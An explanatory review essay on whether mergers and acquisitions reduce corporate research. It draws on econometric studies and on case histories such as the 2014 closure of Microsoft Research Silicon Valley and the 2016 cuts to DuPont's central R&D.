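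One objection is that the targets of failed mergers got better, rather than the acquired companies getting worse, because a company that has just escaped a takeover may feel pressure to prove itself. Seru answers that this pressure should have produced the same gap for mergers within an industry, and it didn't.

The damage came mainly from a decline in the work of inventors who stayed. The average inventor's impact fell by more than half, while people left acquired companies and the targets of failed bids at about the same rate. Ornaghi and Cassi did find more departures at acquired drug companies, but they compared them with companies that nobody had tried to buy. Part of the difference may be that a bid unsettles people even if it falls through.

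Buyers seem to have noticed the problem, because they entered more joint ventures and alliances after diversifying mergers. About 40% of the decline in novelty came from deals followed by such a partnership. Stock market and accounting measures showed no difference in performance between the two groups. Some of the riskier research had probably moved to outside partners, so the loss to the field would be smaller than 60%.

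Citations measure a patent's influence, which is only loosely related to long-horizon research, since a quick improvement to a popular product can also attract many citations. Seru's result for mergers within an industry is consistent with the studies of drug makers, which found the largest losses where the two companies' research overlapped. Those studies counted patents, while Seru measured average novelty per patent, and a company that merges with a rival can file far fewer patents without lowering that average.

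### Could a bigger company do more basic research?

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic argument for the opposite view in 1959. He argued that because nobody can predict where basic research will lead, a company with many lines of business is more likely to have a use for what its scientists find. A hypothetical project shows how this applies to mergers. It costs 40, and its result will be worth 100 in one of ten equally likely fields. A company gains only if it does business in that field.

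| Company | Fields | Expected value | Worth funding at a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 30 | No |
| B | 4 to 6 | 30 | No |
| A and B merged | 1 to 6 | 60 | Yes |
| A merged with a rival in the same fields | 1 to 3 | 30 | No |

Nelson's argument therefore favours diversifying mergers, the kind that hurt R&D in Seru's study. In the 2015 version of their paper, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi tested the argument by tracking how widely each company's sales were spread across industries. Companies that narrowed their range of industries went on to publish fewer papers, and investors put less value on each paper. The value of a paper did not fall among companies that broadened their range. Patents and R&D spending showed no reliable link with range.

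This supports Nelson, but it can't explain much of the general decline, because the average company's sales became only about 6.5% more concentrated in 27 years. Part of the link may also be mechanical, because a company that sells a division narrows its range and also loses the papers of the division's scientists. The study adjusts for size, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The test does not appear in the published version, which mentions narrower companies only as one possible cause of the decline.

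Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated Seru's comparison of completed and abandoned deals and, like Seru, found that acquired companies became less innovative. But they also found that conglomerates spent less on R&D than single-business companies and got more innovation out of it. The advantage was larger where the divisions used related technologies or where a senior executive coordinated their research. Owning several businesses may help innovation only when a senior executive understands the science well enough to move a discovery to the division that can use it.

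The most striking evidence that mergers can build up research comes from *Factories of Ideas?* (Creanza, 2025), which studies the merger wave of 1895 to 1904. More than 2,600 American companies combined into a few hundred, some of which dominated their industries. US courts had ruled that cartels were illegal but mergers were not, so companies that wanted to limit production and stabilize their prices had to merge. Because they did not merge to do more research, any later change in their research is easier to attribute to the merger.

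Creanza added up the patents of the companies in each merger and compared the total with that of similar companies that didn't merge. Among companies that already had patents, annual filings rose by about six after the merger, to roughly four times the earlier number. Breakthroughs, meaning patents that were both unlike earlier ones and influential on later ones, rose about sixfold. The merged companies were 16 percentage points more likely to set up a research laboratory, and about half of the extra breakthroughs came from inventors who lived within 50 kilometres of one. Inventors became more productive when they joined a company with a laboratory, so these companies weren't simply hiring better people.

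Creanza estimates that, across the economy, the merger wave raised breakthroughs by 30% in science-based fields such as chemistry and electronics and lowered them by nearly 7% in fields such as textiles and farming. Long-horizon research gained the most, the reverse of the modern pattern. Most of the mergers were between direct competitors, and those mergers produced similar gains on their own, so diversification, Nelson's explanation, was probably not the main reason.

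The most likely reason is that the typical merger joined about ten companies that were each too small to run a laboratory. Six extra patents a year is a large increase only because the companies had so few to begin with. When two companies that already have large laboratories merge today, neither needs the other to afford one. Creanza's result is more relevant to a small research company that can't pay for expensive equipment by itself.

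### Did corporate laboratories decline at all?

In a preliminary draft, *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, Knott and Vinokurova (2021) question whether there was a decline. They used published directories of American industrial laboratories to count those that reported to company headquarters rather than to a single division. The share of listed R&D companies with such a laboratory rose from about 15% in 1975 to 35% in 1995.

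This is consistent with the fall in papers. The directories include laboratories that develop products, and the companies with headquarters laboratories in 1997 were on average half the size of the others and 40% younger. Many more companies may have had a laboratory while old giants such as AT&T, with its Bell Labs, did less science in theirs. The records also stop in the late 1990s, before several of the best-known closures.

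Knott and Vinokurova then asked whether laboratories made R&D more productive. Their measure, RQ, is the percentage by which a company's revenue rises when it spends 1% more on R&D and changes nothing else. After matching companies with and without laboratories on size, age, patents and R&D spending, they found that a laboratory lowered RQ by 0.004, or 3.5% of the average, which they called negligible.

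Two undated conference abstracts from the same project, which appear to be later, use directories from 1921 to 1998 and reach more negative conclusions. *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity* reports a 4.3% fall in productivity, and *The Report of Corporate Research Labs' Death Was an Exaggeration* reports a "lab penalty" of 4.7% to 11%. The estimated effect has been negative throughout, but it was first treated as too small to matter and is now the main finding. The first two figures are so close that the change between them is mostly one of interpretation. Until a final version explains the rest of the change, the safest reading is that laboratories did not raise their owners' productivity on this measure.

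The researchers blame laboratories that had cut themselves off from the rest of the company. In case studies of three industries, they compared a company that got a lot out of its R&D with one that got little, and the weaker company had an insular laboratory each time. If they are right, the isolation that lets long-horizon research survive budget reviews also makes it less useful to the company funding it.

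However, RQ reflects only the revenue of the laboratory's owner. Knott and Vinokurova allowed for delays of several years between having a laboratory and earning more from it, but measures of this kind leave out the value of discoveries that other companies turned into products. Xerox's work on the graphical interface would count only as a cost to Xerox.

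## Why were corporate laboratories closed, and where did the research go?

Xerox's Palo Alto centre, best known for inventions that Xerox failed to sell, also led to a line of other laboratories. Bob Taylor, who ran its computer science group, left in 1984 to found the Systems Research Center at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and a dozen of his researchers went with him. Roy Levin and Mike Schroeder, who had worked for Taylor at both places, founded Microsoft Research Silicon Valley in 2001. *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs* (Singer and Malkhi, 2017) traces this history and adds a fourth laboratory, at the software company VMware, where Malkhi worked after Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory.

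Unlike statistics on patents and papers, case histories can sometimes explain why a company closed a particular laboratory, because the people involved wrote down what happened and what reasons they heard.

### Microsoft Research Silicon Valley

Researchers at the Microsoft laboratory chose their own problems and published their results. Many worked on distributed computing, which makes many machines behave as one reliable system, and others worked on privacy, security and the related mathematics. Levin and Schroeder had learned this way of running a laboratory from Taylor, and *A Perspective on Computing Research Management* (Levin, 2007) set out its principles. Two of the researchers held the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Microsoft had announced the second award, Leslie Lamport's, six months before it closed the laboratory.

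On Thursday 18 September 2014, according to Singer and Malkhi, the researchers at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley woke to a 7 a.m. email calling them to a meeting with the vice-president for research. At 10 a.m. most of them received notice. The laboratory shut the next day, according to the Computing Research Association's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley*. Omer Reingold, one of the dismissed theorists, wrote on the group blog Windows on Theory (2014) that cardboard boxes were waiting when the researchers got back from the meeting, and that they had until the end of the weekend to clear their offices.

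GeekWire reported that Microsoft said it was cutting about 50 research positions. Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014) also gives 50 researchers, 15 of them theorists, although readers pointed out that the staff list was out of date. Microsoft's *Roy Levin*, a profile of the lab's co-founder, puts the staff at about 65, and press reports at the time said 75. The higher figures may include people whom Microsoft kept.

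### Was this a merger effect?

The closure came five months after Microsoft completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business for about $7 billion, and it was part of a plan to cut up to 18,000 jobs. The merger may therefore have led to the researchers' layoffs.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's new chief executive, gave most of the answer in *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture* (Nadella, 2014), the email announcing the cuts. He expected about 12,500 of the jobs, or 69%, to go as Microsoft absorbed the phone business. He attributed the other 5,500 or so to simplifying the rest of the company, for example by removing layers of management.

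The laboratory's job losses belong with the 5,500 cuts among employees who hadn't come from Nokia. Its researchers didn't duplicate any of the Nokia engineers' work, and Microsoft said it would consolidate some of the laboratory's work at its laboratories in Redmond, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The proportions are also similar. Microsoft had about 127,000 employees, of whom about 28,000 had come from Nokia, so the 5,500 cuts were 5.6% of the other 99,000. Microsoft Research had just over 1,000 people and lost about 50 of them, or nearly 5%.

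Harry Shum, the executive in charge of research, wrote in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that every organisation within Microsoft had to take part in the job reductions. This suggests that Microsoft Research received a quota and met most of it at one laboratory. When a reader of Windows on Theory proposed this explanation, Reingold replied that managers who appreciated the laboratory would hardly have removed "a well-functioning organ" when they could have trimmed fat elsewhere. But a quota can explain how many jobs were cut even if it doesn't explain why this laboratory was chosen.

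A purchase can also harm research by using up money, but Microsoft wasn't short of it. According to Microsoft's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), revenue rose from $73.7 billion in the year to June 2012 to $86.8 billion in the year to June 2014, and only about $2 billion of the 2014 figure came from Nokia's phones. Microsoft held $85.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It wrote off $7.5 billion on the phone business in the spring of 2015, more than six months after the laboratory closed.

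An acquisition can hide a cut in R&D spending. Microsoft's R&D spending rose 6% in the year of the closure, from $11.38 billion to $12.05 billion. But the Nokia phone business it had bought added $739 million, more than the entire $665 million rise. Excluding that business, spending fell by $74 million, or 0.7%.

The merger seems to have had little to do with the closure of the Silicon Valley laboratory. It did cost some engineers in Finland their workplace. eWeek's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100, Closes Research Lab* (2014) reports that Microsoft planned to consolidate phone engineering at two Finnish sites and phase out a third, at Oulu. Oulu is therefore a much better example of a merger's effect on R&D.

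### Why this laboratory?

Microsoft called the closure an "organizational consolidation" and gave no fuller reason. Saving money can't have been an important reason. Even at $1 million a year each, 50 researchers would have cost $50 million, less than half of 1% of the R&D budget.

The laboratory's defenders said it had also paid for itself. Sergey Yekhanin, Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues had found a way to store data in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, with fewer spare copies. When a disk fails, the system rebuilds its contents by reading only a few other disks. According to a comment on Windows on Theory, one collaborator's home page put the benefit to Microsoft at hundreds of millions of dollars. Reingold said the sums were huge but that he could not disclose them.

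Reingold speculated that Microsoft Research was moving away from academic-style work and closed its most purely academic laboratory as a signal to everyone else. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Microsoft SVC* that he had heard the decision came from internal politics. Lipton (2014), in *Microsoft Closes SVC*, was less surprised than most because, in his experience, support for very speculative research depends on a company's cash flow, and Microsoft was under pressure as customers moved from personal computers to phones. He also passed on a friend's view that nobody senior was left who could protect investments that would take ten years to mature.

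The friend's view fits the facts better than a shortage of cash does. Rick Rashid, who founded Microsoft Research in 1991, had retired as its head more than a year before the closure, and Nadella had been chief executive for only seven months. A company can lose that kind of protector without a merger. But the only evidence is the order of events, and the accounts by the researchers and their friends include no explanation from anyone who made the decision.

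Some of Aaronson's readers thought he was second-guessing managers who knew more than he did. They asked who should have gone instead if Microsoft had to cut jobs. They also suggested that, since Microsoft had kept Yekhanin, it might have assessed people one by one and kept those worth their pay. Aaronson replied that this was like a beach town keeping the one lifeguard who had saved a life and firing the others, who happened to be off duty.

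This disagreement depends on how much researchers differ in their chances of success. Suppose each of 50 researchers costs $1 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of finding something worth $500 million. The laboratory costs $50 million a year and produces $250 million a year on average, but in about 60% of years nobody finds anything. Keeping only last year's winner would keep one-fiftieth of the chance of another discovery. If instead a few people are far more likely to succeed than the rest, keeping past winners is sensible. Microsoft's managers may have believed that researchers differed this much, but one profitable discovery is very weak evidence for it.

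### The open letter and the replies

On 14 October 2014, 28 computer scientists published an open letter to Shum and two other research executives, objecting mostly to how Microsoft had closed the laboratory. Universities hire once a year, so people dismissed in September might have to wait a year for an academic job, and few other employers supported the kind of long-term research the laboratory's staff did. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reports that the signatories also wrote that they could no longer recommend Microsoft as highly to their students. They asked Microsoft to help pay for temporary places at universities, and to explain its plans for research and for the careers of its remaining researchers.

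Shum replied a week later. He said the decisions had been complicated and painful, and promised that Microsoft would join the effort to help those affected. He pointed out that Microsoft Research still had more than 1,000 people and was one of very few industrial organisations doing open, academic-style research. He didn't say why Microsoft had chosen this laboratory or closed it so quickly.

Matt Welsh, a computer scientist working in industry, thought the letter was haughty and factually wrong. He believed Silicon Valley companies were already heavily recruiting all of the researchers, so he called the idea that they would be jobless for a year "delusional". He added that universities could offer short-term contracts if they wanted to. The roughly 75 people affected were a small part of Microsoft Research, and he said Google hired several times that number every week. He also thought that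 companies such as Google did much of their research inside product teams, and that students should prepare for that kind of career instead of an academic ideal that industry had largely abandoned.

The readers who objected most to Welsh's argument were worried about the researchers' work, not their incomes. One wrote that moving to Google would mean a completely different way of working, and that anyone who wanted to continue their own research agenda would have to go to a university. Welsh agreed that people who wanted academic-style research would probably have to do that, so he and the signatories hardly disagreed about what would happen. He was right that the researchers would find jobs, but the signatories were worried about whether the research would continue.

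Readers of Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014) disagreed about what Microsoft owed its researchers. One defended the timing, saying that autumn was the best time to dismiss academics because they would have two or three months to prepare applications, and that researchers given a year's notice would spend it looking for jobs. Others answered that Microsoft had let people believe its research posts were nearly as secure as tenure, and so had recruited people who already had tenured positions or could have got them.

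The second argument is about the closure's effect on future research. Researchers will start a ten-year project if they expect their laboratory to last, but will keep to work that looks good in the next job search if they expect to be dismissed with a day's notice. After the closure, Reingold advised industrial researchers not to rely on managers, to make sure their current job would help them get the next one, and to keep publishing or releasing code that outsiders could judge. This advice is sensible for the individual but makes long-horizon work less likely, including at the 11 Microsoft laboratories that stayed open. Aaronson knew of people at those laboratories who were already looking to leave.

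### Where the people and projects went

Microsoft seems to have kept only a few of the researchers. Aaronson had heard that about 10% received offers elsewhere in the company, including Yekhanin, the Turing Award winners, and Cynthia Dwork, who led the work on differential privacy. Gopalan also joined a group in Redmond. If the laboratory had 65 people and lost 50, nearly a quarter stayed, so 10% may be too low.

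The others spread across Silicon Valley companies and universities. Theorists at Berkeley and Stanford offered them space to work, and Aaronson expected his group at MIT to help host some. Singer and Malkhi report that former colleagues reached leading technical positions in industry and academia, but that the critical mass the researchers had formed together was "lost forever". Researchers can do well individually even when their group is lost, as with the scientists of acquired drug companies.

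The laboratory's finished projects are easier to trace. The next table draws on Singer and Malkhi and on *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved* (Bailis, 2014), a database researcher's list.

| Project | What it does | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise to published statistics, so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person | Apple and Google were putting it into products by 2017 |
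| Local reconstruction codes | Rebuild lost data by reading only a few disks | Stayed in use in Microsoft's cloud storage |
| Dryad and Naiad | Divide large calculations among many computers | Open source; later systems such as Spark use ideas found in Dryad |
| Pileus | Lets a program choose how up to date its data must be | A Microsoft cloud database adopted similar ideas |
| TLA+ | Lamport's language for describing and checking the design of a system | Amazon was using it by 2014 |

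Everything in the table existed before the closure, and most of it was public, so the closure could not erase it. Closing a laboratory prevents the research its staff would have done next, which no list of finished projects can include. Reingold wrote that Microsoft had carelessly dropped projects it had valued, although he thought others might pick them up.

Differential privacy also shows how hard it is to judge this kind of research in time. Dwork and her colleagues established the field in 2006, and their work won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, in 2017. Singer and Malkhi say that Microsoft didn't use it, while Apple and Google adopted it about a decade after the first work. A manager reviewing the laboratory in 2014 would have seen eight years of admired papers with little to show in sales. Closing it might even have been right for Microsoft's shareholders,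 because most of the benefit was about to spill over to competitors. But the wider field would have lost a great deal if Microsoft had never paid for the research.

### DuPont's Central Research and Development

DuPont's central laboratories were older than Microsoft's. Their chemists created nylon and an early synthetic rubber, and one, Charles Pedersen, shared the Nobel Prize in 1987. They once published more papers in the top-tier *Journal of the American Chemical Society* than either MIT or Caltech, according to *What DuPont's deep R&D cuts mean for science* (2016), a summary from the journal's publisher.

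In early 2015 the investor Nelson Peltz tried to replace four of DuPont's directors. Bill George (2015), who opposed the campaign, wrote that Peltz had openly said he wanted to shut the central laboratories and split the company into three. According to *Corporate America Is Turning its Back on Science* (Matthews, 2015), Peltz criticised DuPont's spending as bloated, while the chief executive, Ellen Kullman, defended the company as one of the few large enough to solve big problems through science. Peltz lost the shareholder vote, but Kullman stepped down that October. In December, DuPont and Dow announced that they would merge and then split into three companies.

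Within days, a memo from DuPont's chief technology officer leaked to the trade press. The blog Chemjobber (2015) quoted the report, which said the company would redesign Central Research and Development as a unit called Science & Innovation from 1 January 2016. DuPont ordered an immediate stop to laboratory work and told researchers to label their samples and leave everything else alone, according to Fox Business' *Did DuPont Just Ensure 3M's Future Dominance?*

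DuPont's layoffs began in January. Its materials and molecular sciences units had about 330 employees at the start of 2015. DuPont laid off 173 of them and moved 63 to its business divisions. Only 34 remained, so about 60 others must have left in some other way during the year. *Amid cuts DuPont redeploys scientists*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that one researcher had asked more than two dozen colleagues what happened to them: 15 had lost their jobs, 9 had gone to business divisions and 2 had kept their posts. The people who moved may have kept their salaries, but they were now working on a division's products. *DuPont Cutbacks Send a Chill through Delaware's Science Community*, in Scientific American, reported that DuPont and its partners also planned to turn part of the site into a research park for outside companies.

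It is difficult to say how much of this the merger caused. DuPont closed the laboratories after announcing the merger, but some 20 months before completing it at the end of August 2017. The two companies were still separate, so DuPont can't have been removing work that duplicated Dow's. Peltz's pressure came before the merger and had the same aims, so it probably contributed to both the merger and the closure, which would fit the fall in papers after other hedge fund campaigns. DuPont was also expecting a difficult year for sales, and had announced 6,000 job cuts in three rounds between 2008 and 2012, according to the European Rubber Journal.

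The merger plan could still have mattered in another way, because DuPont had agreed to break itself up. Nelson's argument for diversified companies then applied less to DuPont, and no single successor had a reason to pay for the whole laboratory.

Statistical studies can miss cuts made before a merger is completed. Ornaghi, for example, compared R&D after each merger with R&D in the year before. For DuPont's merger, completed in 2017, the baseline would be 2016, when the company had already dismissed most of its central researchers, so the comparison would miss that cut.

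### Digital, Bell Labs and IBM

At Digital's laboratories, a merger did come first. Taylor's Systems Research Center had built Petal, which pooled the disks of many machines into one virtual store, and AltaVista, an early web search engine. Compaq, which mostly made personal computers, bought Digital in 1998. It kept the centre open, and Levin, who had succeeded Taylor as director in 1996, stayed on under Compaq. By August 2001 he was at Microsoft, starting its Silicon Valley laboratory. A study that counted only laboratories closed within a year or two of a merger would record the centre as a survivor, although it had lost its director and a competitor had gained a laboratory run in the same way.

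Bell Labs is the most famous industrial laboratory, and mergers came late in its decline. Its parent, AT&T, had a monopoly on most American telephone service and could afford research with no obvious use. Lipton writes that Shen Lin, a mathematician there, spent years on the busy beaver problem, a puzzle about the limits of what computers can calculate, and that his director, Ron Graham, had to argue with senior managers every year to keep him. In 1970 Lin and Brian Kernighan found a method for dividing networks into parts. Engineers have used it and later versions of it for decades, including to lay out computer chips.

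AT&T's monopoly ended in 1984. In 1996 the company split off its equipment business as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs, while AT&T kept a smaller research group. Reingold later worked in that group and saw heavy layoffs. He recalled that people doing excellent applied work were the first to go, because the company had changed its business model. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia bought the combined company in 2016. By then Bell Labs had been losing its protection for over 30 years, first through competition and then through a break-up rather than a merger. Lipton still thought it strong in 2014, although it was no longer the leading laboratory.

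IBM cut back its research without any merger. Moshe Vardi, who worked there until 1995, wrote in Communications of the ACM that a record quarterly loss of nearly $3 billion in 1992 led IBM to hire a new chief executive and move its research division towards technology it could sell soon. Many researchers left during the 1990s. Vardi saw a general pattern in which a company that dominates a market can afford broad research, then loses its dominance and turns to more urgent needs.

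Microsoft fits Vardi's pattern only loosely. Its hold on personal computers mattered less as phones spread, but its revenue was rising, and its commercial cloud business more than doubled in the year after the closure. It is also easy to say afterwards that a company had lost its dominance, so anyone testing the pattern would have to decide which companies were losing theirs before looking at what happened to their laboratories.

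### What famous closures can't show

| Laboratory and owner | What happened | Did a merger come first? | Was revenue falling? | Notice | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley laboratory, Microsoft | Closed, September 2014 | Yes, but of an unrelated phone business | No | One day | Published work, storage codes in use, a few staff |
| Central R&D, DuPont | Replaced by a much smaller unit, January 2016 | Announced but not completed | Sales outlook was weak | A few weeks | 34 of about 330 staff in two units |
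| Systems Research Center, Digital | Passed to Compaq, 1998 | Yes | Yes, at Digital before the sale | No closure at the time | The centre, for some years |
| Bell Labs, AT&T | Passed to Lucent, then Alcatel-Lucent, then Nokia | No, a break-up did | Yes, at Lucent after 2000 | Gradual decline | A smaller laboratory |
| IBM Research, IBM | Moved towards near-term work, 1990s | No | Yes, with record losses | Gradual change | Most of the laboratory |

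Microsoft and DuPont made their cuts shortly after new chief executives arrived, and IBM got a new one partway through its cuts. A change of chief executive is more consistent across the cases than a merger or falling revenue, and it fits the idea that long-horizon research relies on protection from particular executives. But boards tend to replace chief executives when a company is in difficulty, and that difficulty could have led to the cuts anyway.

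A more basic problem is that the table lists only laboratories that something bad happened to. To find out whether mergers make closures more likely, we would also need to know about laboratories that stayed open, both at companies that merged and at companies that didn't. An invented example shows how misleading a list of closures can be.

| | Laboratories | Closed within ten years | Share closed |
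|---|---|---|---|
| Owner merged | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Owner did not merge | 60 | 15 | 25% |

In this example, mergers make no difference to the closure rate. But 10 of the 25 closures (40%) followed a merger, so someone who studied only the closures could easily write 10 convincing stories about mergers that destroyed research. If merging companies had closed only 5 of their 40 laboratories, mergers would have protected laboratories, and the same person could still write 5 such stories.

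A list of closures leaves out the laboratories that stayed open in similar circumstances. Microsoft had 12 research laboratories in 2014 and closed one. The other 11 stayed open under the same owner and new chief executive, and after the same purchase of Nokia. A list of closures also leaves out the many laboratories that few people remember. Singer and Malkhi cite counts of American companies with research laboratories that rise from nearly 300 in 1920 to about 3,000 in the 1940s. Most of those laboratories have presumably closed, merged or changed beyond recognition, and almost nobody has written about them.

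Fame also distorts the record. We know what happened in Mountain View on 18 September 2014 almost hour by hour because the people dismissed were well-known scientists with blogs and friends at leading universities. The engineers at Oulu, who lost their site because of the merger, appear much less in the same debate. The surviving accounts also come mostly from people who admired the Mountain View laboratory, and they are much more likely to mention researchers who went on to do well than those who gave up research after the closure.

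## When has acquired research survived or grown?

Research at an acquired company doesn't always shrink. Ali-Yrkkö and Kauhanen (2024), in *Impact of Acquisitions by Foreign Companies on Innovation Activities*, followed Finnish companies that foreign buyers acquired between 2010 and 2021. Three years after the purchase, the share of staff who worked in R&D was about 0.9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of error from almost no change to a rise of 2 points. Some research may still have been lost, because the share can hold steady while the whole company shrinks. Even so, the result is much better than the falls of 25% or more in patents at merged drug companies.

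### Access to a larger market

*Innovation and Foreign Ownership* (Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas, 2012) uses a yearly survey of about 2,800 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006. Foreign companies took majority ownership of 165 of them, and they chose strong ones. A company in the top quarter of its industry by sales was about 15 percentage points more likely to attract a foreign buyer than one in the bottom quarter.

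To allow for this, Guadalupe and colleagues compared each company with itself before and after the purchase, and gave extra weight to independent companies that had looked likely to attract a buyer. With those adjustments, sales rose by 18% after a purchase. Output per worker rose by 11%, about a third of the raw difference.

The companies also modernised. Guadalupe and colleagues counted the years in which each one had reported a new production process, and this running total rose by about 0.6 more at the acquired companies. That is better read as a little over half an extra year of innovation than as the 57% higher chance of innovating they describe, because the measure adds up yearly answers. The gain came from companies that bought new machines and reorganised work at the same time. New products also increased, but that result was not statistically reliable after the adjustments.

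They explain that the cost of an improvement is largely fixed, while its value grows with the number of units the company sells. Suppose a new process costs €150,000 and saves €1 a unit. A company that sells 100,000 units will not pay for it, but if a foreign parent's distribution network raises sales to 200,000 units, the improvement becomes worth buying. This also explains why buyers prefer strong companies, which already sell more.

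The survey allowed a direct test because it asked companies how they exported. Those that began exporting through a foreign parent introduced more new processes and more new products. In most versions of the analysis, foreign ownership had no reliable effect on processes after accounting for exports through the parent. The test is imperfect because parents choose which subsidiaries to bring into their export networks, and they probably choose those they already plan to modernise.

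A bigger problem for long-horizon research is that Guadalupe and colleagues count any technology new to the company as innovation, including a machine its parent has used for years. A company can adopt a lot of new technology while closing its laboratory. That may be why Stiebale and Reize (2011), in *The impact of FDI through mergers and acquisitions on innovation in target firms*, found that R&D spending fell at small and medium-sized German companies after foreign purchases. (FDI, foreign direct investment, means buying or building a business abroad.) They also found that these companies became much less likely to innovate at all, so the results for the two countries do conflict.

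The buyer's technology also seems to matter. García-Vega, Hofmann and Kneller's *Multinationals and the Globalization of R&D* found that the most technologically advanced buyers were more likely to close a Spanish target's research, but when they kept it, they hired more highly skilled researchers and passed on more of their own knowledge. According to a University of Nottingham summary, the risk of closure was greatest with American, German and Japanese buyers, and patents rose most at the subsidiaries that received the most knowledge. Buyers presumably kept the better laboratories, which would explain some of that rise.

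### Purchases made during a crisis

Critics of foreign takeovers worry most about purchases in a slump, when good companies are cheap and buyers may only want a bargain. To test this, Garcia-Vega, Gupta and Kneller (2023), in *Is acquisition-FDI during an economic crisis detrimental for domestic innovation?*, used another Spanish survey, of about 9,150 firms a year, to compare purchases in 2005, when the economy was growing strongly, with those in 2008 and 2011, at the start of two recessions.

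They paired each acquired firm with one that stayed Spanish-owned, was in the same industry, fell on the same side of the median for size, and had been about equally likely to attract a foreign buyer. Either both firms in a pair had done R&D before the purchase or neither had. This gave 90 pairs for 2005 and 167 for the crisis years, which they followed through the year of purchase and the next two years.

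| Change compared with matched firms | Bought in 2005 | Bought in 2008 or 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm does its own R&D | −12.8 points | −4.6 points |
| Number of R&D staff | −39% | −12% |
| New products | Fell | Rose |
| New production processes | Rose, but not reliably | Fell |

So research shrank after both kinds of purchase, but much less after purchases made in a crisis. The difference in R&D staff is statistically significant, but the difference in the chance of doing any R&D is not in most versions of the analysis.

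Garcia-Vega and colleagues attribute the pattern to what companies lose by diverting people from current production. In a boom, an engineer working on a future product is not helping to meet today's orders. In a slump there are fewer orders to miss, and a new product takes fewer sales from existing ones. Most companies would like to develop new products in a slump but can't borrow enough, and a foreign parent can supply the money. The results fit this account, since the swing between boom and crisis was larger in industries that rely heavily on outside finance.

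R&D at the matched Spanish firms without a foreign parent stayed roughly level during the recession, so research cuts at those firms don't explain why the acquired ones look good by comparison. The pattern also held when Garcia-Vega and colleagues included every purchase from 2005 to 2012. But the evidence comes from one country and one boom, and the firms bought in 2008 lost a significant amount of research.

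The firms bought in 2005 did not rebuild their research when the recession arrived, although diverting staff to it cost less by then. This suggests that the buyer's decisions in the first year or two tend to last.

### Companies sold in distress

The firms in that study were not failing, since buyers in the crisis years picked companies that were larger and more productive than average, as they had in 2005. By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Welfare Losses Associated with Fire Sales Are Smaller than Previously Documented* (2020) defines a fire sale in the legal sense as a deal in which the seller is bankrupt, is liquidating, or is restructuring its debts at a loss to its creditors. A court or the creditors control much of such a sale, and they have little reason to care what happens to the research.

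Patents from bankrupt companies seem to go to worse owners. *Bankrupt Innovative Firms* (Ma, Tong and Wang, 2022), a study of three decades of American bankruptcies, found that companies sold their most important patents rather than marginal ones. Lenders who held the patents as security drove almost all of this pattern. The inventions then spread more slowly, and patent trolls, companies that buy patents mainly to demand payment from others, were more likely to buy them. *Selling Innovation in Bankruptcy*, an earlier account of the same research, reports that these patents were also more likely to be separated from their inventors.

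*Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) found that American inventors produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, and that the loss was larger for those who relied on teamwork. The loss was smaller where an industrial company bought the business or former collaborators moved together. A purchase may therefore protect research at a failing company, because the team would otherwise be broken up. Danzon and colleagues found that many small drug companies sell when they run into financial trouble, so this reasoning applies to many deals.

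An acquisition can also relieve a shortage of money before it becomes a crisis. *Do Acquisitions Relieve Target Firms' Financial Constraints?* (Erel, Jang and Weisbach, 2013) examined 5,187 European acquisitions from 2001 to 2008. Afterwards, the acquired companies invested more, held less cash and no longer cut investment as sharply when their income dipped. A ten-year research project needs that steadiness. But the study measured investment in general, and according to the NBER summary, it could include only targets that remained separate subsidiaries. It therefore omits companies that were completely absorbed, which are the most likely to have lost their laboratories.

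### Does the prospect of a sale encourage research?

These studies all start with an existing company, but the prospect of an acquisition can also affect research years earlier, by giving founders and investors a reason to fund it. Phillips and Zhdanov (2012), in *R&D and the Incentives from Merger and Acquisition Activity*, model an industry with one large company and one or two small ones. Any of them can try to innovate, and the large company can also buy a small one that succeeds.

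Suppose a start-up can spend 30 on a project with a 20% chance of success. If the project succeeds, the start-up could earn 100 from it alone. A large company could earn 250 because it has more customers and more products that could use the result. If the two split the extra 150 equally, the start-up sells for 175.

| What the start-up expects | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Worth spending 30? |
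|---|---|---|---|
| It can't sell | 100 | 20 | No |
| It can sell and gets half the extra value | 175 | 35 | Yes |
| It can sell but gets a quarter of the extra value | 137.5 | 27.5 | No |

Without the prospect of a sale, nobody starts the project. The last row shows why Phillips and Zhdanov stress bargaining power. A start-up with only one possible buyer may get too low a price to justify the research, so mergers among large companies could discourage research at small ones. The large company may also do less research itself because it can wait and buy the start-up. Phillips and Zhdanov offer this as another explanation for Seru's finding that innovation falls at conglomerates after mergers.

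They tested the model on 11,288 listed American companies. Companies spent more on R&D relative to their sales when their industry had seen more acquisitions over the previous three years, and small companies responded most. A typical increase in acquisitions (one standard deviation) went with about 8 cents more R&D per dollar of sales.

A new technology could drive both acquisitions and research, as in the study by Kulick and Card. Phillips and Zhdanov control for demand in each industry. They also use changes in share prices that have nothing to do with technology. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares, which makes the companies it holds cheaper to buy. This makes the argument much stronger than a plain correlation between mergers and R&D.

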